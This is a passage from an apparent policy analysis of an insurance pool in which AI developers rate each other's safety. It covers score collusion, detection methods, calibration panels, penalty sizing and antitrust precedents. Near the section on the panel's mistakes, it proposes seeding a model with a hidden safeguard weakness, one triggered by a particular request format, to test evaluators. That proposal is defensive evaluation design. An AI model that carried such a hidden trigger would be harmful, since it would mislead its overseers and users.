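| C | 5 (−0.8) | 5 (−0.8) | – | 5 (+0.4) | 5 (+1.0) | 5 (+0.2) |
| D | 6 (0.0) | 6 (0.0) | 6 (+1.0) | – | 2 (−2.1) | 6 (+1.0) |
| E | 6 (−0.6) | 6 (−0.6) | 6 (+0.4) | 6 (+0.5) | – | 6 (+0.4) |
| F | 6 (−0.8) | 6 (−0.8) | 6 (+0.2) | 6 (+0.4) | 6 (+1.0) | – |

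The three false scores stand out, and the method correctly estimates that C is one point stricter than average. But the estimated pair terms are only about half of the four points that the false scores added or removed. The rest goes into estimates that make A and B look like generous raters and safer companies, and D like a strict rater. Correcting for severity therefore slightly helps A and B, the two developers that colluded, by raising them from plain averages of 6.6 to 6.8 each.

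The panel check works much better against a rater that marks everyone down equally. Under the proportional formula, a rater can gain by doing this dishonestly, and its scores look exactly like those of a strict rater. The pool can subtract the markdown without deciding whether the rater was lying.

### Why a shared bias is invisible

Suppose all six raters add two points to every score they give. The table then looks the same as if all six developers were two points safer and every rater were honest. To see why, add any number *k* to every developer's quality and subtract it from every rater's severity:

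(quality + *k*) + (severity − *k*) = quality + severity

Every score is the same in both cases, so no statistical method can tell them apart, even with a century of scores. As when every developer has a partner, premiums under a fixed total don't change, but the scores mislead a regulator that uses a fixed standard.

A small pool also provides too little data. With six developers and two raters for each, there are twelve scores. The staff have to estimate six qualities and six severities, which comes to eleven numbers once they fix the overall level. That leaves one spare piece of information for detecting every pair term and all the noise. If every developer rates every other, there are 30 scores and 19 spare pieces.

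The obvious test for reciprocal leniency is whether the pair terms in the two directions are correlated. Six developers form 15 pairs, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the table it is about 0.59, but only because the example has no noise. If scores also varied at random by about a point, the correlation would typically be about 0.3, and the staff would find nothing unusual. Combining several years of scores could reduce the noise, but it wouldn't distinguish reciprocal leniency from two developers sincerely admiring each other's safety methods, because that pattern would also last for years.

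### What detection methods achieve at conferences

Computer scientists have worked on the same problem in academic peer review, where the data are far richer. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a test for detecting people who rank their competitors in a self-serving way. The test measures how much each person's ranking improved the final position of their own work, compared with a random ranking. It then repeats the calculation many times with the works shuffled among different authors. If the rankings helped the real authors unusually often or by unusually large amounts compared with the shuffled results, somebody probably manipulated their ranking.

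The test rarely flags an honest group, as long as the organizers assigned the works at random and raters' honest opinions don't depend on their own work. The second condition may not hold for AI developers that have committed to different safety methods.

To see how often the test catches real manipulation, the researchers had 55 students play a game in which each ranked four competitors of known quality. They told the students to manipulate their rankings. For four rounds the other players were honest bots, and most students soon learned to put their closest competitors last. In the fifth round the students played against each other.

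| Round | Detection rate with impartial rankings | Detection rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

The researchers, who knew the right answers and had nothing to gain, supplied the impartial rankings. These rankings made the test much better at detecting manipulation because the students had chosen strategies to beat honest opponents. Against the other students' distorted rankings, the same strategies often failed, so there was nothing for the test to detect. Stelmakh and colleagues attributed the poor result in the fifth round to an unlucky assignment of players. The lesson for a pool of raters is that their scores become much more informative once there are impartial scores to compare them with.

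Collusion rings are harder to find. Jecmen and colleagues planted rings of ten reviewers who bid on all of each other's papers, then tried to detect them using only the bids. On average, the group the best method picked out had at most a 31% overlap with the real ring. Colluders who escaped every method tested still got to review up to 30% of each other's papers. These methods wouldn't work in a pool that accepts no requests, because there would be no bids to examine.

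*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* describes a score-based method that deletes every review by a suspected group and recalculates which papers would get in. If the group's own papers lose more places than those of random groups of the same size, the method flags the group. Two other measures check whether outsiders' scores rise after the deletion and whether reviewers disagree unusually strongly about the group's papers.

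In simulations with planted rings, the three measures together reliably detected most kinds of ring once the ring had about 25 members in a pool of 136 reviewers. When the method had to search a large conference without a suspect to start from, its broadest version flagged about 80% of the colluders, but nearly half of the people it flagged were innocent. With larger rings, more than 90% of the people a stricter version flagged were colluders, but it found only about a fifth of the members.

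This approach can't work in a single year with six developers. One of the 15 possible pairs has to look the most suspicious, and an innocent pair will do so by luck one time in 15, or 6.7%. That is too high even for the 5% significance level, and the researchers wanted 1%. Collecting more years of data helps, because the same innocent pair would come top three years running only once in 225 times. But detection also fails once a ring reaches half of the pool, which here takes only three developers.

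### Rating some cases again

A calibration panel provides honest scores to compare with the peer scores. After the peer scores are sealed, the pool draws three of its six developers at random, and the panel rates them on the same scale without seeing the peer scores. The draw has to come after the sealing because raters that knew which developers the panel would check could score those honestly and lie about the rest.

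The staff then subtract the panel's score from each peer score. If A gave B a 5 and the panel gives B a 6, the gap is −1. Each developer the panel rates produces one gap for each of its two raters, so a rater gets one gap a year on average.

A single gap says little about a rater's severity, because the rater and the panel both make random errors. The staff should therefore correct for only part of it at first:

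estimated severity = average gap × *n* ÷ (*n* + *v*)

Here *n* is the number of gaps, and *v* is the variance of the noise in one gap divided by the variance of severity among raters. If the peers' random errors, the panel's random errors and the differences in severity each have a standard deviation of one point, *v* is 2. If A's first gap is −1, the staff add a third of a point to A's scores. If A's gaps average −1 after four checks, they add two-thirds of a point. They apply the correction to every score A gives, including those for developers the panel did not draw.

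The severities have to come from the panel, not from a statistical comparison of the peers. Suppose the developers are arranged in a circle and each rates the next two. If everyone deserves a 6 and gets it, except that A gives C a 2, a least-squares correction estimates that the developers that rated A were a little strict and puts A a full point above the pool's average, even though nobody's opinion of A has changed. A could then profit from the scores it gives, even in a pool with an impartial premium formula.

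The panel could score the same transcripts and documents that the peer rater used, which takes little work and is enough to expose a score that the evidence doesn't support. But if A skipped the tests that B would have failed, or ran them badly, only new tests will show it. A sensible compromise is to re-score the files in every case the panel draws and run new tests in some of them.

The pool should publish the gaps between raters' scores and the panel's, since raters and regulators both need to know how far they can trust the scores. Naming the rater behind each gap would undo the secrecy that protects honest critics. Publishing each rater's average gap over several years is safer, because it can show that A scores 0.7 points below the panel on average without revealing what A gave B.

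### How large a penalty has to be

Correcting severity does little about a lie aimed at one developer. To deter that, the pool has to make lying a bad bet. Let *g* be what a rater gains from a false score, *q* the chance that the pool catches it, and *P* the penalty. Assume that a rater that is caught also loses the gain, because the pool recalculates the premiums. Lying then earns *g* with probability 1 − *q* and costs *P* with probability *q*, so it doesn't pay if

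*P* ≥ *g*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

A and B each save $40 million a year by giving each other 10s. If the panel rates half of the developers again and recognizes a false score half the time, it has a one in four chance of catching any given false score. To cancel the expected gain, the penalty then has to be at least $40 million × 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or $120 million, which is more than the premium either developer would pay under honest scores. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the penalty would have to be at least $360 million.

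Recalculating the premiums doesn't take back a gain made in the market. Suppose A's low score for B saved A $7.7 million on its premium and also won it customers worth $30 million. A keeps those customers even if it is caught. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty needed to deter A is about $143 million, compared with about $23 million if A had gained only the premium savings.

Small lies are hard to deter. Suppose again that peers and panel each make random errors with a standard deviation of one point, and that the pool treats a gap of more than about 2.8 points between their scores as suspicious. An honest rater would exceed that gap in about 5% of the cases the panel checks. The next table shows what happens if B deserves a 6, A gives it less, and the panel checks half of the developers each year.

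| A's score for B | A saves | Chance of being caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.0m | 5% | $38m |
| 4 | $4.0m | 14% | $25m |
| 2 | $7.7m | 40% | $12m |

The smallest lie requires the largest penalty because it is easily mistaken for an honest difference of opinion. Honest raters would sometimes be falsely accused, so a $38 million penalty would cost an honest developer an average of nearly $1 million a year for each rival it rates. Once A accounts for the risk of being penalized even when it is honest, the penalty needed to deter the one-point lie rises to about $69 million, and false accusations would cost honest developers even more.

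It seems better to penalize only large gaps and let small ones accumulate, though even that is slow. To show at the same standard of evidence that A regularly takes a point off B, the panel would have to check A's score for B about eight times, which would take 16 years if it draws B every other year.

A large gap shouldn't automatically lead to a penalty, either. A may have given B a 2 because it found a real danger that the panel missed, so the panel should read A's reasons and try to reproduce what A found before deciding anything. Otherwise A will learn to guess the panel's score and submit that.

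### Paying raters to agree with each other

Having the raters check each other could avoid the cost of a panel. Peer prediction rules pay each rater according to how well its reports match those of the other raters. If the others are all honest and careful, a rater matches them best by being honest and careful too.

The simplest agreement-based scheme rewards raters whenever they agree, but then they can all write "safe" every time and collect the full reward. More sophisticated schemes subtract the agreement expected by chance. Suppose careful raters call half of the developers safe and half unsafe, and agree 80% of the time. Two raters who answered at random in those proportions would agree 50% of the time, so careful raters earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Two raters who always write "safe" agree every time, but their expected agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing.

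Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that raters can get around this by basing their answers on something they can all see without doing any work. In a pool, this could be last year's scores. If every rater calls the top half of last year's ranking safe and the bottom half unsafe, they always agree and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than they would earn from honest work.

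No payment rule based only on the raters' reports can distinguish agreement about safety from agreement about something irrelevant. Gao and colleagues prove that for any such rule that doesn't require knowing in advance how the raters' opinions are distributed, there are situations in which every rater would be better off if they all used the low-effort signal. In some experiments participants reported honestly, but in another they settled on uninformative answers. The heads of six AI companies wouldn't need a signal to coordinate their scores, since they could agree on them by phone.

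The alternative is a spot check. With some probability, a trusted evaluator rates the same case, and the rater's pay depends on how closely the two agree. The rest of the time the rater gets a fixed payment. What other raters do no longer matters. A rater will do careful work if the chance of a check is at least

cost of careful work ÷ extra reward for careful work when checked

If careful work costs $500,000 more than a quick guess and earns $2 million more when the pool checks it, the pool has to check 25% of the time for careful work to break even.

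Gao and colleagues prove that replacing the fixed payment with peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of spot checks the pool needs to make honesty the best outcome for all the raters, even though peer prediction uses a second source of information. Their proof covers the mechanisms they studied, which include nearly all those in the literature that work without such advance knowledge. Under peer prediction, raters who have coordinated on a signal that takes little effort to observe lose money by leaving the group, and the spot checks have to outweigh that loss too. Under the fixed payment, the checks only have to make doing the job worthwhile for each rater individually.

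The proof assumes that raters care about their pay and their effort but not about who gets a good score. Developers in a pool care a great deal about who does, so the reward would also have to outweigh what they could gain from a false score. The penalty formula gives an idea of how large the reward would have to be. Still, the result is a good reason to spend money on a panel rather than on a clever formula for agreement.

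Gao and colleagues also note that if trusted evaluations cost nothing, there would be no point in asking anyone else. In a small pool, peer ratings may be unnecessary even when trusted evaluations cost $2 million each. Three panel ratings would add $6 million to the $24 million bill for peer ratings, while a panel that rated all six developers would cost $12 million and need no peers. The case for peer raters therefore depends on their expertise. If the panel could hire people just as good, the pool would be paying extra for scores that it then has to check.

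### How re-checks have worked in accounting

American accountants still review each other's work, and they re-check some of those reviews. Florida's institute of accountants, FICPA, must re-check at least 2% of each year's reviews, including at least four of specified types. It picks some at random and others because something looks wrong, and its committees can also ask for a check on a particular reviewer.

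The national institute, the AICPA, provides a second layer of oversight above the state bodies. Its staff and volunteers sit in on meetings of the committees that accept review reports. It also runs an "enhanced oversight" programme and lists the serious departures from professional standards it finds. Each year the AICPA reports whether this oversight met the programme's own requirements, most recently in its *2025 Annual Report on Oversight* (2026).

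A 2% re-check rate would be far too low for a pool. With twelve peer ratings a year, it would mean one re-check about every four years. Even if a re-check always exposed a false score, the penalty would have to be 49 times the gain to deter cheating, or nearly $2 billion for a $40 million trade. Accountants can manage with less because a reviewer's costs don't depend on the verdict, and because targeted checks concentrate on the doubtful cases. The back-checks of pollution auditors in Gujarat are a closer model, since auditors there earned more when their readings proved accurate.

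### How an expert panel grades AI developers

A panel already grades frontier developers publicly, though no premium depends on its grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected the evidence. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

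Anthropic came first in the July 2026 edition with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts graded against absolute standards, which a pool needs because peers' scores can't fix the overall level. Averaging also limits the effect of one biased expert. If all seven experts grade an area and one lowers a company's grade by a full letter, the company's score falls by 0.14 in that area and by 0.02 overall. The effect is larger in areas that fewer experts grade.

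The index in its current form would be a poor basis for premiums. Indicators within an area have no fixed weights, so each expert decides which matter most. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one expert is unusually strict. The index also relies mainly on a survey and on what companies publish, and the institute can't verify their claims. Only five of the nine companies returned the survey. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't respond, so its grade may reflect silence as well as bad practice. The institute also says it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights, which a pool would want to know.

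Choosing indicators also involves some judgment about policy, and a panel with no commercial stake in the scores can still have strong opinions about how the industry should behave. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey, and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A developer that opposes such a ban could reasonably object to paying a higher premium for saying so.

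Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, left much less to individual discretion. They scored the written safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and published the reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check which passage a disputed score depends on. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. But the study covers only what companies promise, so a developer could raise its score by rewriting a document without changing its practices.

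Both assessments put Anthropic first, but their agreement confirms less than it seems to, because the index used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study of safety policies, for one of its six areas. A pool's panel should publish its reasons and use fixed weights, as Stelling and colleagues did, and also have access to things that companies don't publish.

### Who pays the panel, and who lets it in

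Evaluators are currently weakest on access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, and OpenAI agreed on five business days for evaluating GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told Huo that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

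An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR, which says it accepts no payment from AI companies, has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because its staff are to evaluate Anthropic from the inside while another part of the firm promotes Anthropic's products to businesses.

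AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes proposals for developers to choose and pay the private organizations that certify them. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on the assessment. A pool achieves this only in part, because the developers own its insurer. A panel that the pool hires therefore works for the companies it rates, though not for any one of them. If most members were careless, they might vote for a more lenient panel or a smaller budget.

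The pool could guard against this by fixing the panel's budget for five years or so and having people outside the industry appoint its members. The membership contract should give the panel at least 20 business days with each model and the same material peer raters see. A developer that refuses access should get a low default score, because otherwise refusing would be the easiest way to avoid a bad score. Panel members should agree not to work for any of the developers for some time after leaving the panel.

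Independent evaluation is of little use if no one acts on the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, reviewed 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings that pointed to significant risks. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower. Governments did little more. Of 211 findings of possible safety hazards, 40 had some documented influence on policy, and only one led to binding action.

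A panel in a pool has an advantage here because its findings change the scores, which change the premiums, whether or not the developer responds.

### The panel's own mistakes

Correcting peer scores to match the panel's also copies the panel's errors into them. If the panel is a point too strict with everyone, the error can't be detected from the scores, and each developer pays $25 million too much under the fixed tariff. Under a fixed total, the same error makes careful developers pay too much. A developer that deserves an 8 when the other five deserve a 6 should pay $54.5 million, but it pays $64.3 million if all six scores are a point too low.

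A panel's error about one developer can also affect other developers' scores. Suppose B deserves a 6 and both of its raters say so, but the panel misunderstands B's methods and gives it a 3. Both raters now look three points too generous. If this is their first check, the correction takes a point off every score they give, including those for developers the panel never examined. This is a good reason to give B and its raters a chance to reply before the staff recalculate any scores.

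Panelists are also likely to share blind spots with the peer raters they check. Few experts on frontier models work outside the companies, and many of those who do have worked for one of them or hope to. If panelists and peer raters all learned the same tests in the same places, they will agree about dangers that none of them knows how to measure.

If two separate teams rated some of the same cases, their results would show how much the panel's scores depend on who is on it. To find errors that both teams share, the pool needs cases where it already knows the answer. It could commission a model with a hidden weakness, such as a safeguard that fails when a request arrives in a particular format, and put it among the real models. This would show how often the panel finds a known fault, and the pool could run the same test on the peer raters.

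## Penalties and competition law

If the panel shows that A gave B a false score, the pool can punish A under the contract every member signs. Competition law may add to that penalty, because victims of an illegal agreement between rivals can recover three times their losses in court. The pool itself could also face legal risk, since it is a group of competitors deciding what each of them pays.

### What a pool can do by contract

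| Penalty | What the pool should have to show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the score | The evidence doesn't support it | The remaining rater may be an ally |
| Remove the staff who gave it | Several unsupported scores, or evidence left out | A's managers can send other people with the same orders |
| Surcharge A | A knew the score was false | Courts may not enforce a large surcharge |
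| Expel A | Serious, deliberate falsehood, after a full hearing | The pool loses a contributor and may face an antitrust suit |

Discarding a score needs the least proof because the pool doesn't have to accuse anyone of lying. But B may then challenge honest scores. Suppose B deserves a 3 and everyone else a 6. One rater honestly gives B a 3 and B's ally gives it a 10, so B averages 6.5 and pays $89.4 million. If B gets the 3 discarded, its average rises to 10 and it pays nothing. The pool should therefore replace a discarded score with the panel's own score.

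Banning A from rating altogether would hurt the pool too, because with fewer possible raters B would be more likely to draw its ally.

A surcharge should depend on something more direct than a gap between A's score and the panel's, such as a message between A and B or a test result that A left out. Suppose one score in ten is a lie of four points. With the same random errors as in the earlier examples, the panel would flag about 80% of the lies it checked and 5% of the honest scores, so 64% of the flagged scores would be lies. That might meet the usual standard in civil cases, "more likely than not", but more than a third of the accused would be innocent. If the lies were only two points each, most of the accused would be innocent.

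Messages are easier to find if one of the parties hands them over. The US Justice Department promises not to prosecute the first cartel member to confess, if that member meets certain conditions. A pool could likewise waive the surcharge for the first developer to report a trade of high scores. This would help mainly when one partner already suspected the other might report the trade.

The size of the surcharge is a legal problem because American courts generally enforce an agreed payment for breach of contract only if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm. Deterring A and B from giving each other 10s could take a penalty of $120 million each. But the other four developers get their $80 million back once the pool recalculates the premiums, so a court might treat the surcharge as an unenforceable punishment. Courts often give associations more freedom to discipline their own members, so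 the pool might do better to write the surcharge into its membership rules, though a statute allowing fines would be safer still.

If the pool expelled A, the other members would each have to pay $120 million instead of $100 million, and A's rivals would have voted to shut it out. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member without a hearing was not automatically illegal, but said it could be if the cooperative had market power or controlled something businesses needed to compete. A pool would control such a thing if the law required developers to have cover and no other insurer sold it. Neutral people should therefore decide whether to expel a member.

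### Why raters may retreat to the middle

Suppose A finds a danger and thinks B deserves a 2. A expects the panel to give B a 2 if it finds the same danger and a 6 if it doesn't, and considers both equally likely. If the pool punishes any gap of more than 2.8 points between a rater's score and the panel's, an honest 2 has a 50% chance of getting A punished. A 4 is within two points of either result, so A can give it without being punished. If B's other rater also missed the danger and gave a 6, A's 4 raises B's average from 4 to 5, and B pays $120 million instead of $138.5 million.

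When several raters reason like this, their scores agree more closely but give the pool less information. A rater that documents a danger should therefore face no penalty for scoring far from the panel, even if the panel can't reproduce what it found. The pool should punish raters for misstating or hiding evidence. It has to pursue those that hide dangers as readily as those that invent them, because raters will stop criticizing if only criticism can get them into trouble.

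### What a lawsuit could add

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A private plaintiff who wins collects triple damages and legal fees.

When A and B trade 10s, the other four lose $80 million. Triple damages would be $240 million. If A and B split that evenly, each would pay $120 million, three times what it saved, so the trade would lose money on average if the chance of losing in court were above one in three. A false 2 from A costs B $38.5 million. Triple damages would be about $115 million, or 15 times A's saving, so a one-in-15 chance of losing in court would be enough to deter A, leaving aside anything A gains in the market.

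Antitrust law is least likely to apply to a harsh score. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and a developer can mark down a rival on its own. Section 2 covers companies acting alone, but only if they monopolize a market or come dangerously close to doing so. The rival would usually have to sue under state law, for instance for trade libel, and show that the developer knew the score was false or didn't care whether it was. The developer would reply that a safety score is an opinion.

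### Three cases about rivals who judged rivals

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market until Hydrolevel introduced a version with a time delay and won over an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the society's subcommittee on the relevant part of its boiler code. He and his colleagues drafted a question about time delays with the help of the subcommittee's chairman. The company sent it to the society, which sent out an answer written by the same chairman. The answer suggested that a time delay was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller used it to turn customers away from Hydrolevel.

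McDonnell & Miller's successor and the chairman's employer settled. The society went to trial and argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court held it liable by six votes to three because the men had acted with the society's apparent authority. The majority reasoned that the threat of damages would make the society police its own volunteers. The dissenters objected to imposing triple damages on a nonprofit that had not known what was happening. The Court was deciding who was liable for an antitrust violation, and it did not say which safety opinions would amount to one.

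A pool would be in much the same position as the society. If A and an ally agreed to mark B down, and the pool issued the result under its own name, B could sue the pool as well as the raters. The members own the pool, so B might pay part of its own damages.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring tried to keep plastic pipe out of the National Electrical Code. A private fire-safety association publishes the code, and many state and local governments adopt it. When a proposal to approve plastic pipe went to a vote at the association's 1980 meeting, the steel companies brought in 230 new members to vote against it. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

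Allied Tube argued that it had been trying to influence governments, which antitrust law generally allows. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result. Complying with the letter of the association's rules did not protect the steel companies. But the ruling covered only the harm that the association's decision itself caused in the market, not the harm from governments adopting the code.

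The distinction between harm from a private scheme and harm from government action matters when a pool's scores also go to regulators. If A's harsh score raises B's premium, the private scheme causes the harm. But if a regulator sees the score and delays B's next model, A can argue that it was only petitioning the government. Lawyers disagree about how far the legal protection for petitioning covers deliberate lies.

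Allied developers could also vote as a bloc on the committee that chooses the tests and weights. aicentral warns in *The “Safety” Cartel* that an AI company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes it. The fire-safety association had let the steel companies buy a majority, though it was not a defendant. A pool should limit how many votes allied developers can cast and give people without a commercial stake enough seats to block them.

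*Patrick v. Burget* (1988) is the case closest to peer rating. Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, an Oregon town of about 10,000 people. He turned down a partnership in the local clinic and opened a competing practice. The clinic's doctors made up most of the staff at the town's only hospital. They largely stopped referring patients to him, and one of them later asked the hospital to review his privileges, which he needed to treat patients there. Another clinic doctor chaired the hearing. Patrick resigned before the hearing was decided and sued the clinic's partners. A jury awarded him $650,000 on his antitrust claims, and the judge tripled that amount.

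An appeals court found substantial evidence that the reviewers had acted in bad faith, but it considered them immune because Oregon required hospitals to carry out peer review. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that immunity. Private parties can claim a state's immunity only if state officials have and use the power to review particular decisions, and no Oregon official could overrule a hospital's decision about a doctor's privileges. The justices did not say that peer review by competitors was illegal in itself, and they left it to Congress to decide whether reviewers needed more protection.

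A state law that merely required AI developers to rate each other would therefore not protect them or the pool. A public official would need the power to examine and change A's score for B. The Standards Authority that three developers plan to launch without government oversight could not claim this immunity.

### Is a trade of high scores an unlawful agreement?

The argument that trading high safety scores violates competition law starts with *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). A group of dentists agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The Supreme Court found the agreement unlawful without requiring a detailed study of the market, and it rejected the dentists' claim that they were protecting the quality of care. If developers A and B agree to give each other 10s, they too are competitors withholding information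 an insurer needs.

A defence lawyer would answer that A and B have not agreed on prices or output. Courts usually judge cooperation inside a joint venture under the "rule of reason", by whether it does more harm than good to competition. If premiums are lump sums, the trade may not change what customers pay. The other four developers lose $20 million each, but they could recover that by suing for fraud or breach of contract.

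Members of the public harmed by an accident would have more trouble suing under antitrust law. According to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), a federal court dismissed Michigan's suit accusing oil companies of conspiring to delay renewable energy. The court considered most of the alleged harm too indirect.

The link to premiums probably strengthens the case against A and B. Skadden also reports that a California appeals court, in a suit about the rates health insurers pay, held that such payments are "prices" under the state's antitrust law, whether they are called purchases or reimbursements. A court could similarly treat premiums as prices, especially if the pool charges for each unit of use.

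But premiums also allow A and B to claim an exemption. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, except for boycotts and coercion. Setting premiums is normally part of that business. In *Union Labor Life Insurance v. Pireno* (1982), however, the Supreme Court held that the exemption didn't cover an insurer's use of a committee of chiropractors to review whether another chiropractor's treatments and charges were reasonable. This was partly because the reviewers came from outside the insurance industry, as AI developers would. But the chiropractors were reviewing claims, while developers' scores would set the price of cover, so A and B may still have an argument for the exemption. The exemption wouldn't protect the pool if a court regarded an expulsion as a boycott.

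On balance, a secret trade of high scores looks hard to defend, because the joint scheme is useful only if the scores are honest. Raters who are generous out of courtesy, with no understanding between them, haven't broken Section 1, because it requires an agreement. A pair of high scores is therefore weak evidence of a violation without messages or other signs of a deal.

### The immunity Congress gave medical reviewers

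Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in 1986, while Patrick's case was still in the courts. It was worried that doctors would stop reviewing each other if they could be ruined by a lawsuit. The act protects the reviewing body and its members from damages under most laws, including antitrust law, if they

- reasonably believed that they were improving the quality of care
- made a reasonable effort to find the facts
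- gave the doctor adequate notice and a fair hearing
- reasonably believed that the facts justified the action.

Courts presume that the reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor shows otherwise. Under the act's model for a fair hearing, no one in direct economic competition with the doctor can sit on the panel. People who only supply information are immune unless they know it is false. The federal government and state attorneys general can still sue, the act doesn't block civil rights claims, and a court can still order a hospital to restore a doctor's privileges. A hospital can lose its immunity for three years if it fails to report disciplinary actions to a national database.

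Supporters say the act protects honest critics who have nothing to gain from a long court case. Opponents complain of "sham peer review", in which a hospital uses the procedure to get rid of a competitor or a troublemaker. They object mainly that courts generally ask whether a reasonable reviewer could have done the same, and pay little attention to the actual reviewers' motives. In 2004 a Dallas jury awarded the cardiologist Lawrence Poliner more than $360 million after colleagues restricted his privileges. A judge reduced the award, and in 2008 an appeals court threw it out, holding that bad faith did not matter if the reviewers' decision was objectively reasonable.

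Immunity from lawsuits doesn't seem to have ended leniency either. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported in 2009 that nearly half of American hospitals had never sent a disciplinary report to the database. Some of those hospitals may have had nothing serious to report, but immunity gives doctors no positive reason to criticize a colleague.

Copying the medical act for AI would be awkward, because every peer rater is a direct competitor of the company it rates. A better version would treat raters as witnesses and the independent panel as the judge. A would be immune for what it told the panel unless it knew the information was false. The panel would be immune for its decision if it made a reasonable effort to find the facts and gave B a hearing. This would protect an honest 2, even a mistaken one, while B could still sue over a deliberate lie. However, B could threaten A with an expensive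 lawsuit over what A knew, so the law might also make B pay A's legal fees if the claim was frivolous, as the medical act does.

Raters without immunity would have another reason, a legal one, to give 6s. An immunity that ignored motive would let a developer mark down a rival to hurt it and escape liability by citing a few plausible test results. The witness rule seems the best of the three options, but only Congress could make it override federal antitrust law.

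### Where US authorities stood in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain safety conversations between labs. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's top lobbyist said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to talk about safety.

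Stanley Woodward, who is temporarily running the Justice Department's antitrust division, sounded more open two days later, saying the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity cooperation to cover AI. Any frontier lab could have a meeting, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

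The 2014 cybersecurity guidance tells companies that properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the guidance could be a template for sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate on release dates or the pace of development. A peer rater that tells B about a new jailbreak is sharing information much like the kind the guidance covers, but a score that raises B's costs is much less similar.

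No general guidance on collaboration between competitors appears to be in force. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. They had not issued one by July, according to aicentral. The old guidelines would not have helped the largest developers much, because the agencies' promise to leave most collaborations alone covered only participants with no more than 20% of any affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*.

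Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. They disagreed about whether safety can justify a restraint on competition. One thought that the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against harm to competition, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). In that case the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that the engineers had defended as a way to prevent unsafe buildings. A pool's lawyers would therefore do better to argue that accurate scores help competition by letting customers and insurers compare developers than to argue that safety excuses a loss of competition.

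The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* cites, offers partial protection. For some joint ventures that notify the government, it limits liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Since 2004 it has also covered organizations that develop voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures, including when they check whether products comply, but that protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part. Even if the pool qualified, A could still owe triple damages for conspiring to mark B down.

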